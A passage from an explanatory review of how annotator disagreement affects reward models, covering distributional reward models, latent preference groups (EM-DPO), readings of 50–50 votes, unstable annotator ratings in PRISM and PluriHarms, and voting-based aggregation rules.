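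Predicting a distribution helped somewhat. The original average-and-spread method had detection scores of 0.55 on MultiPref and 0.57 on HelpSteer2, but it predicted the preferred response only 53% and 57% of the time. Zhang and colleagues improved it by using ties and the strength of each preference, and by accounting for people's tendency to score similar responses alike. This raised the detection scores to 0.62 and 0.58, and the accuracies to 66% and 68%, which match those of standard models. A third method, which predicts the whole spread of HelpSteer2's ratings, reached a detection score of 0.65. A developer could use these models to flag pairs for review but would miss many disputes.

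Language models used as judges have the same problem. On MultiPref, one judge picked a winner on 73.8% of disputed pairs and 73.1% of agreed ones. Zhang and colleagues used their model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. On 21 of them, the dispute was about whether to comply or refuse. The benchmark's judge always preferred the response that complied, so a developer who deliberately chose a cautious policy would lose points.

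### Can pairwise labels reveal groups?

Disagreement may come from groups of annotators with different tastes, but Raheja and Pochhi report that binary comparisons can't identify these hidden groups. They credit the result to Qin and colleagues, but the paper they cite, *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (2025), is by Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis.

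Suppose each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of known features, and each annotator gives one label. Half of them have weights β and the other half have the opposite weights, −β. If the first half prefers A to B with probability σ(x), the second half does so with probability σ(−x), which is 1 − σ(x). The average is 50% for every pair. A population in which everyone is indifferent would produce labels with the same probabilities, so even unlimited labels can't distinguish the two populations.

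Offering three options at once can distinguish divided people from indifferent ones. Suppose people choose between a short, a medium and a long answer, and each step up in length raises the reward by 2 points for half of them and lowers it by 2 points for the rest. Every pairwise vote splits 50–50, but when all three answers are available, 44% choose the short one, 44% the long one and only 12% the medium one. Indifferent people would choose each a third of the time.

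More generally, Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem from economics to show that having each person choose once among three options is enough to recover the whole distribution of tastes. The theorem requires responses whose features vary enough, tastes that don't depend on which responses people see, and a distribution without too many extreme values. It also assumes that the model of individual choice is correct.

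Chidambaram and colleagues also prove that many binary comparisons from the same identified person can determine that person's tastes, so Raheja and Pochhi's summary, that rankings of three or more responses are necessary, is too strong. The binary comparisons must vary in at least as many ways as there are features, so a realistic reward model would need a great many labels from each person.

Their own method, EM-DPO, looks for groups by giving each annotator a hidden type. (Dawid-Skene instead gives each item a hidden label.) The expectation step calculates

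P(annotator i is in group k) = ηₖ × P(all of i's choices under group k's model) ÷ (the same expression summed over all groups)

where ηₖ is the share of annotators in group k. Suppose there are two equally large groups, and one chooses concise answers 80% of the time and the other 20%. An annotator who chooses the concise answer in three out of four comparisons is then 16 times as likely to be in the first group. The maximisation step trains a separate language model for each group, weighting every label by these probabilities.

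In one test, simulated annotators had three personalities, two of which were exact opposites, and each annotator gave a single label. When annotators chose between two options, the best model for each opposite personality predicted that personality's choices 51.5% and 55.0% of the time. With three options, both figures rose to 58.4%. Models trained with the true personalities reached 76.0% and 77.3%, so in practice the third option closed only a small part of the gap.

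*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, without information about the annotators, a broad class of standard estimators cannot reliably measure how much the reward gap between two responses varies from person to person. Distributional preference learning therefore relies on its assumption about the shape of the distribution as well as on the votes.

### What a 50–50 vote can mean

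Groups are only one possible explanation for an even split. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, show that anonymous forced choices fit three very different situations equally well:

| Behind a 50–50 vote | Two people disagree | One person gives two different answers when asked twice | People choose "no preference" if they can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers | 50% | 50% | 0% |
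| Two camps with fixed views | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody prefers either response | 50% | 50% | 100% |

A developer can identify the fixed camps by asking the same people again, and the ties by allowing a "no preference" answer. Telling all three situations apart requires both. If each person's stable leaning is a number from −1 to 1, the difference between the first two percentages in each row equals half the variance of those leanings. This also holds for mixtures of the three situations.

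Each case needs a different response. Saravanan and colleagues suggest averaging the answers when people waver, personalising when they fall into camps, and asking further questions when they have no preference. Their experiments use only simulated data, and the method assumes that only a person's stable leaning links their first and second answers. Someone who remembers their first answer and repeats it would look like a member of a camp.

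### A better network can expose more disagreement

Even if a developer knew the exact vote shares for every pair of responses, a single score per response might not fit them. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows that the fit also depends on which responses the network can distinguish. The paper divides a reward model's excess loss, meaning how much worse it predicts votes than the true vote shares would, into two parts. The embedding loss comes from responses that the network represents identically, and the agreement cost comes from votes that no set of scores can match.

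In the example about quitting a job, suppose the network can't distinguish A from B, so it has to give them the same score. Together they win 77.5% of their comparisons with C, which a score gap of 1.24 matches exactly. The network's excess loss is 0.128 per pair, all of it embedding loss. A network that distinguishes all three answers has no embedding loss, but no scores fit all three votes, so it has an agreement cost of 0.112. Its excess loss is only 0.016 lower because the agreement cost replaces most of the embedding loss.

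Dong and colleagues found this pattern in ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and comparisons of chatbot answers. As they made the representation more detailed, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. The total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. A reward model that is free to ignore extra detail can't fit the same votes worse when given more of it, so this minimum must come from restrictions on the scores or from imperfect fitting. The trade-off between the two kinds of error doesn't depend on the minimum, and it means that a larger network won't resolve a real conflict between annotators.

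### Is there a stable preference to report?

The methods above assume that annotators have preferences, even if they differ. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many labels may not reflect a preference at all. They draw on sixty years of research on surveys and decision-making, and distinguish four kinds of response:

- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion but answers because the task requires it. In 1964, Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political question at different times often gave nearly unrelated answers.
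- A constructed preference is one that a person forms on the spot from whatever seems relevant. People react differently to "90% survival" and "10% mortality", although the two mean the same.
- A measurement artifact comes from the task itself, for example when someone misunderstands the scale.
- A genuine preference stays much the same over time and across different wordings.

They recommend excluding non-attitudes or giving them less weight, and improving the questions that produce artifacts or unstable preferences. Only genuine preferences should go straight into training or into methods that represent several points of view. A single noise model would treat all four kinds of response alike.

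To look for these problems in real data, Ghafouri and colleagues compared ratings that the same person gave to very similar items in two datasets. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs of ratings (20%) differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, 240 of 673 pairs (36%) did. The paper also reports that a typical PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56% of their pairs. This is far above the overall 20%, so the more consistent annotators must have supplied most of the pairs.

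Some of the changes are large. One person rated a chatbot's greeting in reply to "Hello" on three occasions, giving it 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. In PluriHarms, one annotator rated two similarly dangerous requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 and 0.

The researchers classified 44 cases in which a PRISM annotator gave clearly different ratings to an identical exchange. They judged 25 to be non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, four artifacts and one a genuine but unsettled preference. The non-attitudes make up 57% of these inconsistent cases, not of all labels. The categories also depend on the researchers' judgement of the content. A person who rates a greeting at 10 and then 100 may have no opinion, or may have been careless. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency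 persists among people who pass attention checks.

These are also ratings of single items, and comparisons may be more stable. Someone whose standards drift from week to week could change every rating and still prefer the same response in each pair. But in Wu's choice-blindness test, most people didn't notice that a page had swapped their choice, which suggests that comparisons can be unstable too.

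Inconsistency matters most when it changes the result. In PluriHarms, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed 18.6% of majority verdicts on harm. Annotators with below-median inconsistency rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the others. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer couldn't use them to screen for it in advance.

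This shows that the majority verdict depends heavily on which annotators the developer counts, but not that the filtered verdict is better. An annotator who rates every prompt at 100 is perfectly consistent, while one who uses the middle of the scale can vary in both directions. That alone could make consistent annotators look stricter. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves reward models.

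Asking the same annotator a question repeatedly also can't show that annotators understand the task differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean supportive, and each may apply their own reading consistently. Clearer instructions would address this better than separate reward models.

### The case for a single label

Inferring a single answer still makes sense when the question has one. In the earlier example, the annotators who overlooked the dangerous drug dose made a mistake, and the model shouldn't treat it as a preference to satisfy. Factual errors also contributed to some of the disputes that Zhang and colleagues studied. On such pairs, developers should give more weight to accurate annotators.

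Developers also often need one policy, because a chatbot that knows nothing about its user still has to answer, even if the developer knows that 55% of people would like A and 45% B. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* finds that the best single policy for a mixed population comes from the average reward across types of user. This supports training on one score per response, but that score is an average benefit, which votes alone can't identify. The paper also finds that even a little information about annotators improves the result, and that feedback from every type of user on the same comparison makes it possible to learn the best policy.

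A third defence is to treat the latent label as a summary of conflicting judgements, as Huang and colleagues do. This is reasonable, but a summary of opinion should change when opinion changes. In the example, Dawid-Skene gives the same three labels whether the minority is 45% of annotators or 5%. Bradley-Terry does better by this standard, because A overtakes B once more than two-thirds of annotators rank A first.

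The summary is also misleading if it labels a minority as unreliable. On MultiPref, *RE-PO* gives some annotators low reliability even when it starts by assuming that almost everyone is reliable. The paper calls these annotators noisy, but people with unusual tastes would also get low reliability.

A developer who knows who gave each label can check which explanation is more likely. If the 45 annotators in the example were right only a third of the time and erred independently, any two of them would agree on 56% of pairs, but they agree on every pair. Unusually high agreement among annotators estimated to be unreliable suggests that they share a taste or a mistake.

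### What the alternatives assume

Each alternative to inferring a single truth replaces the assumption that annotators share the same preferences with another assumption. The table applies each alternative to the same 100 annotators.

| Approach | Main assumptions | Best answer |
|---|---|---|
| A separate reward for each group | People belong to a few stable groups, and the developer can tell which group a user is in | A for the 55, B for the 45 |
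| A distribution of scores | The chosen shape is realistic, and the spread reflects differences between people | A by average score, B by worst case |
| The average reward | Strength of feeling is measurable and comparable between people | A or B, depending on how strongly people feel |
| Majority vote on each pair | Everyone's vote counts equally, however strongly they feel, and the votes don't form a cycle | A |
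| Borda count | Everyone's ranking counts equally, and the set of candidate answers is appropriate | B |

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* compares training a model for each group to an election with several winners. Separate models avoid forcing a compromise, but the members of a group can share a mistake as easily as a taste. Annotators who always choose the longer response would get a reward model that scores longer responses higher, and users with a shared false belief could get one that rewards responses affirming it. Chidambaram and colleagues also acknowledge that real preferences probably vary continuously and don't fall into a few types.

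A developer who doesn't know which group each user belongs to still has to combine the models. Chidambaram and colleagues choose the policy that minimises the largest regret, which is the most that any group loses compared with having its own model. In a test with simulated annotators based on opinion polls from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, the largest regret was 1.73, compared with 3.18 for ordinary DPO. In the example, if each step in a ranking is worth one point, this rule chooses B, because the 55 lose one point under B, whereas the 45 would lose two under A. The rule ignores the size of each group, so a very small group with strong preferences can determine the outcome.

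An explicit voting rule makes the compromise visible and lets people argue about it. It doesn't necessarily require a new kind of reward model. Dong and colleagues cite work by Hollender and Kraiczy showing that reweighting the Bradley-Terry loss can make the ranking agree with the majority on every pair, if such a ranking exists. In the example, comparing A with B more often had this effect.

Voting rules usually assume a fixed list of candidates, but a language model can write any number of new answers. The rules also assume that the annotators who vote represent the people who will use the chatbot.
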